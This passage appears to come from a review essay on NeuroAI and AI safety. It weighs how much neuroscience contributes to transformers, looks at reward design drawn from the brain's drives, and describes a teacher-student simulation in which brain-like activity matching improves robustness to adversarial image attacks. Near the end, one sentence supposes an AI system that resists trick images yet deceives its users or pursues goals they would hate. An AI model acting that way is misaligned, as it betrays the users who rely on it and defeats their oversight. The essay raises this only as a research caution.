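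The dispute over Byrnes's preferred order depends on what kind of AGI comes first. The Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* covers his reasons for thinking brain-inspired methods might be the most plausible route to AGI. If he is right, the order of discoveries in neuroscience could matter a great deal. If companies build AGI from successors to today's language models, research on the cortex will do less harm than he fears, and research on the brain's drives will help only if someone can adapt it to a very different kind of system.

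### Whether modern AI still needs the brain

Several neuroscientists have argued that AI has moved away from their field. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* makes the technical case, using the transformer as its main example. Many earlier networks processed a sentence one word at a time and kept a changing internal state, somewhat like the brain. A transformer has access to all the words at once and labels each with its position.

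The essay also argues that the transformer's "attention" has little to do with attention in the brain. Most layers of an artificial network multiply a list of activities by a table of fixed weights, which correspond to synapses. The attention step multiplies lists of activities by each other to score how strongly each word relates to every other word, which neurons could do only awkwardly.

Advocates of NeuroAI disagree about how much transformers owe to neuroscience. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador and his co-authors say that attention in transformers draws on a principle from the cortex, the selective use of limited processing resources. But in a 2024 podcast interview (Middlebrooks, 2024, *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*), Zador called transformers "almost a counter-example" to the successes of NeuroAI because they bear so little resemblance to anything he expects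 to find in the brain. The 2024 statement seems closer to the truth, since a shared general principle is much weaker evidence of influence than a shared mechanism.

The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) uses citations to test the link between the two fields. Its author, Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra, finds that the link is real and growing but narrow. AI mostly supplies tools to neuroscience, and much of what it takes from neuroscience is classical concepts. He concludes that neuroscience has contributed "surprisingly little" to how recent AI works.

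Citations are an imperfect measure of influence, as two replies summarized on The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page argue. One proposes tracing the people who carried ideas between neuroscience and AI, who may never have cited the work that shaped their thinking. The other points to the rising absolute number of AI papers inspired by neuroscience. That number could rise while neuroscience's share of AI research fell, so it is better evidence of continued interest than of importance.

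The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) takes a middle position. It is an interview with David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs, about how the two fields grew apart and where they might meet again. The magazine suggests that AI will probably help neuroscience in the short term, and that neuroscience may help AI in the long term. This is plausible, but it would mean that neuroscience is unlikely to help AI within the next few years, when some people need it to.

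If AI companies rarely use new findings from neuroscience, brain research is also less likely to speed up capabilities. So for most of these projects, the more useful the work is, the more dangerous it tends to be. Interpretability is a partial exception, because methods for studying a network don't require the network to resemble a brain. However, the roadmap suggests applying neuroscience's tools to kinds of network that suit them better, such as state-space models, which keep an internal state that changes over time. Results from those networks may not carry over to transformers.

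Reward design is another possible exception. "What AI can learn from hunger", an essay listed on the same NeuroAI page, argues that a small set of wants in the brain keeps control over a much larger thinking system, and that AI safety researchers should learn from this. Developers could try the idea by training a transformer with the competing reward signals that Marblestone and Payne suggest. However, the brain's drives act on an animal throughout its life, while most AI models largely stop learning when their training ends. Copying the signals without their lifelong influence might lose much of the control.

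Detailed brain data may also teach researchers less than funders hope. The essay on the brain's lack of exclusive rights points out that researchers know every connection in ChatGPT and its strength, yet this hasn't led to an immediate or deep understanding of how it works. A mouse connectome would lack most of the connection strengths. Neuroscientists are also divided about whether models that predict brain activity will help them understand the brain, according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). The innate drives may be easier to understand than the cortex if evolution wired them in much the same way in every animal, but researchers haven't yet shown this for the social drives that matter most to safety.

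### What brain data has done for a safety property

The best evidence concerns resistance to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. According to the roadmap, the most resistant networks on two standard sets of small photographs, trained with ordinary methods, took about as much computing power to train as GPT-3.5 and still did worse than people. Even a modest improvement from brain data would be useful.

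As Balwit mentions in a feature on E11 Bio, researchers have already made image models harder to fool by training them with real neural recordings. The roadmap's simulation is more helpful for judging how far the method could go, because Mineault and his colleagues used an artificial "teacher" network in place of a brain and so could control the amount of data and noise.

The researchers first trained the teacher network to recognize digits, each represented by only 40 numbers, while attacking it throughout. Each attack changed the input in 50 small steps to find the change that would disrupt the network most. They then trained "student" networks of the same design to give the same answers as the teacher and have similar internal activity. They compared this activity by looking at which inputs each network treated as alike. This method doesn't require matching individual units, so researchers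 can also use it with neurons.

The team varied the number of different training examples from 5,000 to 640,000 but kept the length of training the same, so that students with more examples would not have the advantage of longer training. With little data, matching the teacher's activity raised accuracy under attack by 17 percentage points, about three-quarters of the 23 points that adversarial training added.

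This was close to a best case. The teacher had the same design as its students, it already resisted this kind of attack, and the team could read its activity without error. A neuroscientist has noisy recordings from a small fraction of a brain with a very different design. In the second test, with photographs, noise only 5% to 10% as large as the teacher's activity was enough to shrink the benefit and then remove it. Real neurons' responses to the same picture usually vary far more than that. Averaging responses over many viewings would reduce the noise but use up recording time. A good digital twin could help, since it predicts a neuron's typical response without the random variation.

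The attacks in the photograph test took only ten steps, and a more persistent attacker might do better. The team's simulation also doesn't measure other ways a system can fail. An AI system that resists every trick image could still deceive its users or pursue a goal they would hate. For motives like these, the roadmap reports only the one attempt with brain scans of people making moral decisions, which had no effect.

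Experiments with real recordings need a control, because almost any extra constraint during training can change how a network behaves. A team could train one group of networks to match real recordings and another to match the same recordings with the picture labels shuffled. If both groups became equally hard to fool, the improvement wouldn't have come from how the brain represents pictures. If only the first group improved, the team could repeat the test with more neurons, or with recordings from V4 instead of the primary visual cortex, and measure how much each additional hour of recording improves safety.
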